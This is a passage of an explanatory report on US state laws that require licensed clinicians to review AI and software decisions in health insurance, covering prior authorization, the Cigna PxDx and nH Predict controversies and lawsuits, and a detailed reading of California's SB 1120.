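# US state laws requiring licensed professionals to review AI decisions in health care

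## How insurers decide what to cover and how states license health professionals

Human-review laws in US health care are state statutes that reserve certain decisions for licensed professionals when artificial intelligence is involved. States began passing them in 2024, and most cover either insurance or mental health. The insurance laws, such as California's early SB 1120, require a clinician to decide before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. The mental health laws bar or limit therapy delivered by software. According to MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), seven states had passed laws on automation in insurers' advance approval of care by December 2025, and six of them required a person to review every refusal. MACPAC is the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

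States already regulated how insurers decide what to pay for before they passed these laws, and they have controlled who may practice medicine for more than a century.

### One request, from the hospital to an outside reviewer

Suppose a patient has had surgery for a broken hip. Her hospital doctor wants her to spend 20 days in a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy to people recovering from an illness, injury or operation. Traditional Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65, paid an average of $16,000 for such a stay in 2023, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF. Because these stays are expensive, private insurers tend to require the hospital to get their approval in advance, which is called prior authorization.

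The hospital submits the request with the diagnosis, the surgeon's notes and a therapist's account of how far the patient can walk. The insurer's deadline depends on the kind of coverage. According to the Federal Register's *Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (2000), the Labor Department's claims rule for employer plans grew out of a call for decisions within 72 hours on urgent care and generally within 15 days otherwise. If the hospital files the request incorrectly, an employer plan has 5 days to point out the mistake, or 24 hours if the care is urgent, according to the current eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

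Some of the insurer's checks have nothing to do with medicine, such as whether the patient is enrolled, whether the plan covers skilled nursing, whether the facility is in its network, and whether the hospital filled in the whole form. A refusal on one of these grounds is an administrative denial. If the plan excludes a service, the patient's clinical need does not change the decision, so a doctor's review would add little.

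The clinical question is medical necessity, which means whether the service is appropriate for this patient. Here, the insurer must decide whether she needs skilled care every day or could recover as well at home with a visiting therapist. A reviewer, often a nurse at first, compares her record with the plan's written criteria. The insurer may then approve the 20 days, ask for more documents, approve a shorter stay or refuse. A refusal is called an adverse determination. MACPAC and others in the field also count partial denials, such as approving 7 days when the doctor asked for 20.

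Approval for 7 days also means that the insurer will review the case again while the patient is still in the facility, which is called concurrent review. This can happen repeatedly during a stay. The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026) reports that a nursing home executive, who chairs the board of his industry's trade association, said he had to help his facilities' residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, and that they won every time. An insurer can also examine the bill after the patient has gone home, which is called retrospective review. Checks of medical necessity before, during and after care are usually called utilization review, although KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) notes that legal definitions differ between states and the federal government.

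A patient who disagrees with an insurer's refusal starts with an internal appeal, in which the insurer reconsiders its decision. The employer plan of Stryker, a medical device maker, gives members 180 days to appeal the refusal of an urgent request and promises a decision within 72 hours. If the insurer stands by its refusal, the patient may be able to seek external review, in which an organization independent of the plan decides. External review is available only for certain types of claim, and many people do not know they have a right to it. In a 2023 survey cited in KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), only 40% of consumers believed they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

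The best figures on coverage decisions for skilled nursing come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 19 of the organizations that run these plans. In June 2024 they refused 12% of requests for admission. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of those refusals, and the insurers reversed themselves in 95% of the appeals. HHS OIG concluded that some patients had initially been refused necessary care, and it was concerned about the refusals that nobody appealed. That concern also applies under KFF's explanation, which is that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to give way when one arrives, because losing before the independent reviewer would hurt the plan's quality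 rating.

Insurers selling individual plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, refused 19% of in-network claims in 2024. Consumers appealed fewer than 1% of these refusals, and insurers upheld 66% of the decisions appealed. Almost all of the state laws on AI in claims review concern medical necessity, which made up only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for refusing in-network claims. Administrative reasons made up 25%, excluded services 13%, and "other", the largest category, 36%.

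Those laws may affect more than one refusal in twenty, because the HealthCare.gov data cover claims for care that patients have already received. KFF points out that an insurer that relies heavily on prior authorization decides medical necessity before patients receive care, and these data do not show those decisions.

### Where software enters

Insurers automated parts of this work long before AI became a political issue, using rule-based algorithms made up of if-then statements that people write in advance. A rule for the hip patient might approve her stay if she had surgery within the past week and cannot climb stairs, and otherwise send her file to a nurse. When MACPAC interviewed state Medicaid agencies and health plans, all of them reported using automation, most often rule-based algorithms.

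Predictive models rely on past cases. One insurer described its vendor Cohere's use of them in a survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state insurance regulators coordinate. Cohere's software looks for patterns linking patients' characteristics to clinicians' earlier decisions, according to the association's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*. It uses these patterns to calculate the probability that a new request meets the test of medical necessity, and approves the request if the probability passes a set threshold. Predictive models can also estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a facility, a use that has figured in lawsuits over algorithmic denials.

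Language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly handle paperwork. State agencies told MACPAC that they use generative AI to turn faxed requests into searchable documents, extract structured data from free text and summarize reviewers' notes for appeals. Providers use it too. In one case study, drafting a request for orthopedic surgery took 10 minutes with generative AI, down from between one and two hours. This paperwork can still affect the outcome. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, warn that a reviewer who reads an AI-written summary may open the file with a "right" answer already in mind.

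Most insurers say their software may approve a request or pass it to a person, but only a person may refuse it on clinical grounds. Administrative refusals are sometimes automated. One state told MACPAC that its system automatically rejects incomplete requests and prompts the provider to resubmit them. Automating approvals first is practical because insurers approve most prior authorization requests, which makes approvals most of the routine work, and because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money but does not keep a patient from care.

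### The insurance commissioners' survey

The commissioners' survey is the main source for how common these tools are. Sixteen states ran it under their legal authority to examine insurers' conduct and sent out the questions in October 2024. Companies had to respond if they collected more than $250 million in premiums nationwide and sold coverage in one of the 16 states, or if they held a significant share of a market there. Of the 93 companies that answered, 78 (84%) were using AI or machine learning.

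That headline figure is a limited measure of AI use in coverage decisions because it counts any use in the company's health insurance operations, including marketing and fraud detection. The definition of AI included generalized linear models, a family of ordinary statistical regressions, but left out fixed scorecards and distinguished AI from algorithms that follow predetermined rules. The figure therefore misses much of the rule-based software that is common in prior authorization.

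The detailed answers are more useful. These are the figures for the 76 companies that sell individual major medical insurance:

| Use of AI or machine learning | Using, planning or exploring | Already in production |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a service needs prior authorization | 26 | 7 |
| Reviewing prior authorizations for approval | 52 | 29 |
| Reviewing prior authorizations for denial | 9 | 4 |
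| Utilization management in general | 54 | 40 |

The survey's utilization management category is broad enough to include wellness programs. Within it, 14 companies were using, planning or exploring AI for concurrent review, and 18 for downcoding, in which an insurer changes the billing code for a service to one that pays less.

Four companies reported having denial tools in production, which seems to conflict with the industry's firm claim that people make the refusals. But the survey does not establish that those tools issue denials by themselves; a company could have answered yes because its software flags requests for a clinician to refuse. The numbers are also rough. In an overview question, only 18 companies said they had AI in production for prior authorization, but 29 reported it for individual-market approvals alone.

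Regulators also asked what share of each company's algorithms run without human intervention. Of 84 companies, 54 answered none, 27 put the share at 5% or less, and two put it at 75%. The question, which one respondent called a "very poorly worded inquiry", combined all business functions, so the answers don't show how independently the software operates in coverage decisions.

The survey leaves out some of the most important questions. The regulators' own summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner (Humphreys, 2025), covers uses, testing and governance. It mentions no question about how many requests insurers refuse with and without AI, or how often human reviewers overrule the software. MACPAC reports that no study has compared rates of denial, or of wrongful denial, with and without automation. The survey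 covered only individual, group and student policies, so it excluded Medicare Advantage and self-funded plans, in which employers pay claims themselves.

### What a professional license is

A professional license is a state's permission for a named person to do work that the law forbids to everyone else. To get one, a doctor, nurse or psychologist must complete an approved education and pass examinations. Each license has a scope of practice, which defines what its holder may lawfully do. Physicians may diagnose illness, prescribe drugs and operate. Registered nurses may give drugs a physician orders but generally may not prescribe them. Psychologists may treat mental disorders with therapy but in most states may not prescribe drugs.

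A state board oversees each profession. It investigates complaints and can reprimand license holders, restrict what they do, suspend their licenses, or revoke them, which ends their careers in that state. Patients injured by a license holder's mistake can also sue that person for malpractice. A physician who signs off on a decision therefore has a personal stake in it.

Practicing without a license is unlawful in every state, and often a crime. The usual justification is that patients cannot judge a practitioner's competence before treatment, so the state checks it for them. The US Supreme Court accepted that reasoning in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), when it upheld the conviction of a man who had practiced medicine without the state's certificate. Prosecutors generally do not have to prove that a patient was harmed, only that the defendant did the work, or claimed to be qualified to do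 it, without a license.

Licensing law is a convenient tool for legislatures worried about AI. Software cannot hold a medical license, lose one or pay damages. Lawmakers can keep it out of a decision by allowing only a licensed professional to make that decision. They don't have to set a technical standard for AI or prove that a particular product is dangerous, and the state often has a board that can enforce the rule. Existing law may already forbid some of what AI products do. But legislatures wrote the older statutes with human impostors in mind, and it is less clear how they apply to a company whose program gives the advice.

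Insurers have long argued that they decide only what to pay for and leave treatment to the doctor, but courts have not always agreed. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that an insurer's medical director had made a medical decision when he refused to approve gallbladder surgery in advance, and that the state medical board could therefore review his conduct. A patient who cannot afford $16,000 for a nursing facility would probably also consider a refusal to pay for it a medical decision.

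States already regulate insurance companies and license health professionals, and both kinds of AI law use those powers. But federal law governs much of health coverage, including Medicare Advantage and most aspects of self-funded employer plans.

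## The automated insurance denials that prompted the laws

The push for human-review laws in insurance grew out of news reports and lawsuits from 2023. In March, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described doctors at one of the country's largest insurers refusing claims in batches. The same month, the health news outlet STAT reported on nH Predict, a program that estimates how long older patients will need care after they leave the hospital. Its critics say insurers used the estimates to decide when to stop paying. By the end of the year, patients had sued Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana. Two years later, a witness in North Dakota submitted the Cigna article to legislators as testimony.

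### Refusals in bulk at Cigna and UMR

Cigna's PxDx system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) checked claims for care that patients had already received. Its software compared the procedure on each bill with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If the procedure was not on the list, the software marked the claim for refusal as medically unnecessary. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, then signed the refusal. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that these doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 refusals took 10 seconds.

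Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace.

Cigna had been paying many small claims without checking them, because a proper review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars. PxDx saved the company money by making these claims cheap to refuse. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that the company would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. They acknowledged that this would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

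Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, that its doctors did not reject claims without examining them, and that nobody lost care because the reviews took place after patients had received it. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the system approved, so a refusal rate cannot be calculated from the 300,000 refusals. But Cigna declined to answer detailed questions about the figures, and a former executive pointed out that the company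 had been paying these claims before PxDx existed.

A human-review requirement alone might not have prevented the PxDx denials, because a licensed doctor signed them. Many states already required an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refused it on medical grounds, and Cigna nominally had one do so. The Maryland Insurance Administration told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty meeting the state's standard, which calls for objective and flexible evaluation of each case. The problem was that the review had no substance, so a law that required only a clinician's decision could leave such a system in place. The effect of California's SB 1120 and later laws therefore depends largely on what they require the clinician to do.

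PxDx was also not AI in the usual sense. Cigna adopted it more than a decade before the investigation, and it matched codes against a list that people had written. The insurance commissioners' survey would probably not have counted it as AI.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for denied benefits but let them amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). He let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) go forward because Cigna's own rules called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

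InsuranceNewsNet reported that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over PxDx because the judge accepted Cigna's evidence that it had not processed their claims. Patients rarely know which process produced a refusal letter. By August 2026, the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) named only two plaintiffs, and both sides were asking for more time. The court had not yet decided whether the two could represent other patients in a class action.

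The Labor Department brought a similar case that did not involve AI. In July 2023 it sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes claims for self-funded employer plans. The department alleged that UMR had denied emergency room claims based on diagnosis codes alone, when it should have asked whether a reasonable person with those symptoms would have sought emergency care. It also alleged that for several years UMR had denied every claim for a urine drug screening without considering whether the patient needed it. UMR later agreed to pay about $20 million to settle. The department relied on federal employee benefits law, which already required administrators to decide claims on their merits.

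### How nH Predict turns a forecast into a date

nH Predict belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages patients' recovery after a hospital stay on behalf of Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024. The program compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier ones, according to Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Wendell Potter is a former Cigna executive who now writes critically about the industry. For someone recovering from a broken hip, nH Predict would estimate how many days she will spend in a skilled nursing facility, how much movement she will regain, how much therapy she needs and what help she will need at home.

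UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the fullest account of what happens next. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help choose the date of the patient's next medical necessity review. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or sends the case to a medical director. Only the medical directors can refuse care, and UnitedHealth says that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company has about 1,500 coordinators handling continuing stays and about 122 medical directors.

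Even on this account, the forecast influences when someone checks whether the patient still qualifies. Critics say it did far more. Potter cites internal documents, first reported by STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. The target presumably applied to an average across many patients, since 1% of a 17-day stay is about four hours, but it would still give a coordinator a reason to refer a case for denial when the predicted day arrived.

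In one such case that reached Congress, nH Predict projected that a patient admitted to a nursing facility in June 2019 would need 16.6 days of care, and the patient's attorney said that naviHealth ended coverage on day 17. A single case cannot show whether naviHealth ended coverage because of the forecast or whether the forecast correctly predicted when the patient would stop qualifying.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It also says coordinators have not used the tool in prior authorization since May 2023, but that statement does not address its use during patients' stays.

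### The 90% error rate

As Potter explains, the suit against UnitedHealth alleges that 90% of appealed refusals were reversed. This figure is the source of the best-known claim about nH Predict, that it is wrong 90% of the time. The suit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, about two of every 1,000 refusals were appealed and 1.8 were reversed, so the figures don't show how many of the other 998 were wrong.

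Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical. They may have stronger cases or relatives with time to pursue them, and insurers may concede appeals for tactical reasons. An appeal also tests the insurer's decision to stop paying, which UnitedHealth says a physician made, rather than the accuracy of nH Predict. An error rate for nH Predict would compare the days of care it predicted with the days patients turned out to need, including patients whose coverage continued without a dispute.

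High reversal rates are also normal in Medicare Advantage. Potter reports that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of all prior authorization refusals in 2023 and won more than 80% of those appeals. Insurers reversed themselves even more often in the HHS OIG study of nursing facility admissions. These figures make the lawsuit's 90% reversal rate look ordinary and its 0.2% appeal rate look very low, although the lawsuit concerns care that insurers cut short and the other figures concern requests made in advance.

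A better test is to have experts check a sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed them. HHS OIG did this for requests that Medicare Advantage insurers refused in 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules. That study covered many kinds of care and did not isolate the effect of any software. Nobody has published a comparable check of refusals that involved nH Predict.

### Where the nH Predict lawsuits stand

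The lead plaintiff against UnitedHealth is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. The surviving claims rest on a promise in the plan's documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions.

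In its March *Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgment, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The court did not decide the central factual dispute, whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

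*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the plaintiffs to ask for class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. The two sides also disagree about damages. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed in August, the patients argue that they overpaid for insurance because it did not include the review they had been promised. On that theory, they could win damages without proving that any particular patient needed more days in a facility.

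Humana, which also used naviHealth, has faced a similar suit in Kentucky since December 2023. It called the allegations false and argued that patients must first exhaust Medicare's appeals process, McKnight's reported. In August 2025 the judge allowed some claims to continue because they concern whether Humana's contract permits AI in claims review (Mealey's, 2025). The plaintiffs had until June 25, 2026 to seek class certification but told the court they needed more time (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky, *Order*, 2026).

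No court has yet ruled on whether any of the three insurers let software make its decisions. All three cases have survived largely because of the insurers' written promises about who would review claims. An insurer that made no such promise would be harder to sue, which is one argument for putting the duty to review claims in a statute.

### What the Senate subcommittee found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides the most detailed evidence on refusal rates. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused requests for post-acute care, such as nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay, at about three times their overall refusal rates.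 Humana refused them at more than 16 times its overall rate.

UnitedHealthcare's figures changed the most:

| Share of prior authorization requests that UnitedHealthcare refused | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

Regulators were collecting only the overall rate, which barely moved.

The subcommittee linked the rise in nursing facility refusals to naviHealth, noting that 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare. But UnitedHealth said in a court filing that naviHealth began some of this work in July 2019. The refusal rate for post-acute care rose only to 10.9% in 2020, and most of the increase came in the next two years. Several things changed over that period, including the company's other automation projects and the pandemic. The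 subcommittee called the data troubling whether the refusals came from predictive technology or human discretion.

Humana's refusal rate for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat critically ill patients for extended periods, grew by 54% between 2020 and 2022. The increase followed training sessions in which the company stressed to reviewers how expensive these hospitals are. The subcommittee found no evidence showing how much Humana used automation to refuse requests, so software's role in the increase is unproven.

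CVS documents show why an insurer might not want software that only approves requests. The company calculated that it had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by refusing requests for inpatient facilities. When it tested a model designed to maximize approvals, it concluded that the model approved too many requests that should have been refused.

A different UnitedHealthcare tool sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a person. In early tests, reviewers worked faster and refused more requests. The company attributed the extra refusals to evidence that reviewers had originally missed. If so, some of those refusals may have been correct, but they show that a tool can raise the refusal rate even when people make every refusal. The subcommittee wanted federal regulators to require rules that would keep predictive tools from influencing reviewers, and warned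 that pressure on employees was unlikely to appear in computer code or official documents.

### The insurers' pledge

In June 2025, the insurers' trade association AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association organized voluntary commitments on prior authorization from about 50 insurers. The insurers promised to require approval for fewer services and to answer most electronic requests immediately by 2027. They also affirmed that medical professionals would continue to review every request that an insurer declined to approve on clinical grounds, and said this was already the standard.

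That commitment restates the defense UnitedHealth makes in court. It sets no minimum for what a reviewer must read, and the pledge itself carries no legal penalty for an insurer that breaks it. It also covers only requests made before treatment, so it would not have applied to PxDx, which handled bills for care patients had already received.

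## California's SB 1120

California had already made human review a legal duty when the insurers pledged to keep it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1120 on September 28, 2024, and the law took effect on January 1, 2025. It bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. It carries penalties and applies to both prior authorization and retrospective review.

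Two departments regulate health coverage in California, so SB 1120 amends two statutes in nearly the same words. Section 1367.01 of the Health and Safety Code governs health care service plans, such as HMOs, which the Department of Managed Health Care regulates. Section 10123.135 of the Insurance Code governs "disability insurers", a category that in California includes health insurers, which the Department of Insurance regulates. The AI rules are in subdivision (k) of the first statute and subdivision (j) of the second.

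### The gap in the older rule

Both statutes already limited who could refuse care. Under subdivision (e), reprinted in the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), "no individual" may deny or modify a request for reasons of medical necessity except a licensed physician or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues.

That wording restricted which people could refuse care, but it did not clearly require a person to make the decision. Software is not an individual, so an insurer could have argued that an automatic denial was lawful because no unqualified individual had made it. A court might well have rejected this argument, since the rule was evidently meant to leave refusals to qualified people. Another provision required the insurer to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for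 a denial, and an insurer that automated its denials would have had no name to give.

Subdivision (e) had two other weaknesses. It covered denials and modifications but not delays. It also required reviewers to be licensed and competent but set no standard for the review itself, even though the Cigna doctors who signed refusals in batches were licensed physicians.

### Eleven conditions on the software

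SB 1120 applies to any insurer that uses "an artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to review medical necessity, or that works through a contractor that does. Legislators defined AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, but the law also covers software that doesn't meet that definition, so a program like PxDx would count.

Paragraph (1) sets eleven conditions that the insurer must ensure its software meets, two of which concern evidence. The software must base its determination on the patient's own medical history, the circumstances her provider describes and other relevant information in her record, and it may not rely "solely on a group dataset". The word "solely" weakens this rule considerably, because most predictive models also use some facts about the new patient. A program that ended coverage for a broken hip after the average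 length of stay would break the rule, but an insurer could argue that one like nH Predict complies.

SB 1120 requires the software's criteria to comply with state and federal law. The software's use may not unlawfully discriminate, and the insurer must apply it fairly and equitably, including under any guidance from the federal health department. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) explains that federal rules under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the statute's ban on discrimination, already apply to prior authorization software. Under these rules, insurers that receive federal money, including subsidies for marketplace plans, must continually look for and reduce the risk that their tools discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability.

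Four more conditions deal with oversight and privacy:

- The software must be open to inspection by state regulators.
- The insurer must describe its use and oversight in written policies, which anyone may request.
- The insurer must periodically review the software's performance and outcomes and revise it to improve accuracy.
- Patient data may serve only its stated purpose.

The last two conditions are the broadest. The software may not "supplant health care provider decisionmaking" or "directly or indirectly cause harm" to the patient. If the ban on harm is read literally, an insurer would break it whenever its software contributed to a refusal that hurt someone, however careful the insurer had been. Neither department's guidance defines harm or explains how an insurer could show that its software caused none.

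### How legislators arrived at the final wording

Paragraph (2) contains the human-review requirement. It provides that the software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based even partly on medical necessity. Determinations of medical necessity "shall be made only by a licensed physician" or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues. These rules apply even if the software meets all eleven conditions. Software may still issue administrative denials.

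Legislators took six months to settle on those two sentences. Senator Josh Becker wrote the bill, and the California Medical Association sponsored it. In California, a bill's sponsor is the organization that backs it and campaigns for it. The association represents about 50,000 physicians, according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *Assembly Committee Unanimously Approves the Physicians Make Decisions Act*. Becker argued that an algorithm should not have the final say because it does not fully understand a patient's history and needs.

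| Version of the bill (2024) | Decisions requiring a professional | The professional's role |
|---|---|---|
| February 13 | Approvals, modifications and denials, before or during care | A physician supervises the AI |
| April 15 | Denials, delays and modifications | A competent clinician in the same or a similar specialty decides |
| June 20 | Denials, delays and modifications | A competent clinician decides |
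| August 23 | "A determination of medical necessity" | A competent clinician decides after reviewing the case |

The bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Health care coverage* (2024), added only a requirement that a licensed physician supervise AI tools that informed decisions to approve, modify or deny requests. It did not define supervision, so a medical director with general responsibility for a program might have met the requirement while the program issued thousands of denials. It also did not cover retrospective review or non-AI software, and either gap would have excluded PxDx.

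By April 15 the California Legislature had replaced the bill's supervision requirement with conditions on the software and a rule that a clinician make any decision to deny, delay or modify care. Approvals no longer needed a professional, but the clinician making the other decisions now had to have the "same or similar specialty as the requesting provider". A cardiologist's request, for example, would have needed a reviewer with a background in cardiology or a similar field.

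Three insurance trade associations objected in a letter that appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on July 2. The associations argued that insurers did not use automated tools in isolation, that existing law already required competent reviewers, and that doctors who disagreed with a refusal could turn to independent medical review. They said a specialty match would raise costs and limit who could review requests. They asked legislators to delete the whole paragraph on human review, a request that went much further than their complaint about specialties.

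On June 20, the California Legislature removed the requirement that the reviewer have a matching specialty but kept the requirement for a clinician, giving insurers only the narrower change they had sought. The analysis for the July hearing listed no registered opposition, although it still quoted the insurers' letter. A later bill, AB 510, would have required a same-specialty reviewer for appeals of prior authorization denials, but the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it back. The name "Physicians Make Decisions Act" overstates what SB 1120 requires, since the decision-maker need not be a physician or a specialist in the patient's condition.

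The July version of SB 1120 listed nine conditions on the software. Legislators later added the rule on group datasets and the requirement that the software's criteria comply with the law. They also replaced a long list of traits on which a tool could not discriminate, including "degree of medical dependency" and "other health conditions", with a reference to existing discrimination law. This made the bill more workable, because software that assesses whether someone needs a nursing facility has to treat patients differently according to their health.

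No legislator voted against the bill in committee or on the floor. The legislative tracker Plural's *Health care coverage* (2024) records votes of 37–0 in the Senate in May, 76–0 in the Assembly in August, and 40–0 when the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments. The California Hospital Association's *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), a letter on behalf of more than 400 hospitals and health systems, urged Newsom to sign the bill and said that prior authorization often hampers timely care.

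### Whether software may approve requests alone

SB 1120 does not clearly permit automatic approvals, the main use of software that insurers defend. Under the second sentence of paragraph (2), only a clinician may determine that care is medically necessary. An insurer that approves 20 days in a nursing facility because the patient needs them has, in ordinary language, made that determination.

The last amendment supports this reading. Until August 23, the sentence covered "a decision to deny, delay, or modify" care. The California Legislature replaced those words with "a determination of medical necessity" and moved the ban on denials, delays and modifications into a separate sentence. Courts often presume that legislators who change a bill's wording mean to change its effect. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California implements new AI and software regulations for insurers* (2024), summarized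 the result as letting only a licensed physician or health professional determine medical necessity. Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, written by lawyers, also treated that rule and the ban on AI denials as separate requirements.

On balance, the rest of the statute more strongly supports the opposite reading, that software may approve care without a clinician. Clinicians must make determinations "as provided in subdivision (e)", which covers only denials and modifications. Subdivision (d) refers to approvals by "health plan personnel" and does not mention a license, so requiring a clinician for every approval would conflict with a provision that legislators left in place. Paragraph (1) regulates the evidence on which software bases "its determination", which suggests that software may make one. Insurers may also pay for a service without checking whether it is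 necessary, as Cigna did with many small claims before PxDx, so it would be strange to bar them from having software do the check.

The legislative debate leaves it unclear whether clinicians must review AI decisions to approve care. The Assembly committee's summary described the bill as requiring a physician to supervise AI decisions that "approve, modify, or deny" care, but the text before the committee reserved only denials, delays and modifications for clinicians. The medical association told the committee that a provider would have final approval of "any" utilization review decision that AI made or assisted. Becker's press release mentioned only denials, delays and modifications.

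The California Department of Managed Health Care adopted the narrower reading. Its 2024 letter to the health plans it regulates, *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans*, restates the disputed sentence so that it requires clinicians to make the decision only for "denials, delays and/or modifications". The department required plans to affirm that they would follow this rule but did not ask for a similar affirmation about approvals.

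The California Department of Insurance has been less direct. Its 2025 guidance repeats the statute's sentence and does not address whether an approval counts as a determination. Its *Instructions for Utilization Review Policies and Procedures Filings* (2026) bar software from denying, delaying or modifying care, and require insurers that use it for "other" review functions to meet the law's conditions. Those functions presumably include approving requests.

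Neither department's guidance expressly authorizes automatic approvals, and a court could disagree with both departments. But the statute offers good support for an insurer that lets software approve requests and sends everything else to a clinician. The software must still meet the eleven conditions, and it can approve requests only in full, because a partial approval is a modification.

### What software may recommend and what the reviewer must read

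SB 1120 does not prohibit software from recommending a denial. The software may score a request, predict how long the patient will need care, point out missing evidence or suggest 7 days of care instead of 20, as long as a clinician makes the decision. The most relevant limit is the rule against supplanting clinicians. The Department of Insurance interprets that rule to cover determinations of medical necessity, but does not explain in its guidance when a recommendation becomes so influential that it supplants the person receiving it. Neither department addresses whether the reviewer may see the recommendation before reading the patient's file.

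The guidance does not define what counts as a delay under the statute's ban. Software often sends requests to human reviewers, which takes time. If that time counted as a delay, insurers could not use software to sort requests at all, even though paragraph (1) is plainly written for insurers that use it in utilization review. A more sensible interpretation is that software may pass a request along within the statutory deadlines, which are generally five business days, or 72 hours when waiting could seriously harm the patient. A program that repeatedly asked for records the insurer did not need would be harder to defend, because the statute separately limits such requests to information "reasonably necessary" for the decision.

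The statute's requirements for the review itself improve on subdivision (e). The clinician must decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history as applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The July version required only "considering"; legislators added "reviewing" in August. This requirement would prohibit the practice ProPublica reported at Cigna, where doctors signed batches of refusals without opening the files.

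SB 1120 leaves unclear how thorough a clinician's review must be. It sets no minimum time and does not require the clinician to read the whole record or write down an independent opinion. Nor does it say whether an AI-written summary can replace the original notes. A reviewer who spends two minutes on a summary has arguably considered the patient's history, but only the parts the software selected. The managed care department repeats the statutory standard without explaining it. The insurance department's 2025 guidance omits the law's words "reviewing and considering" and mentions only the reviewer's license and competence.

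### A nursing facility request under SB 1120

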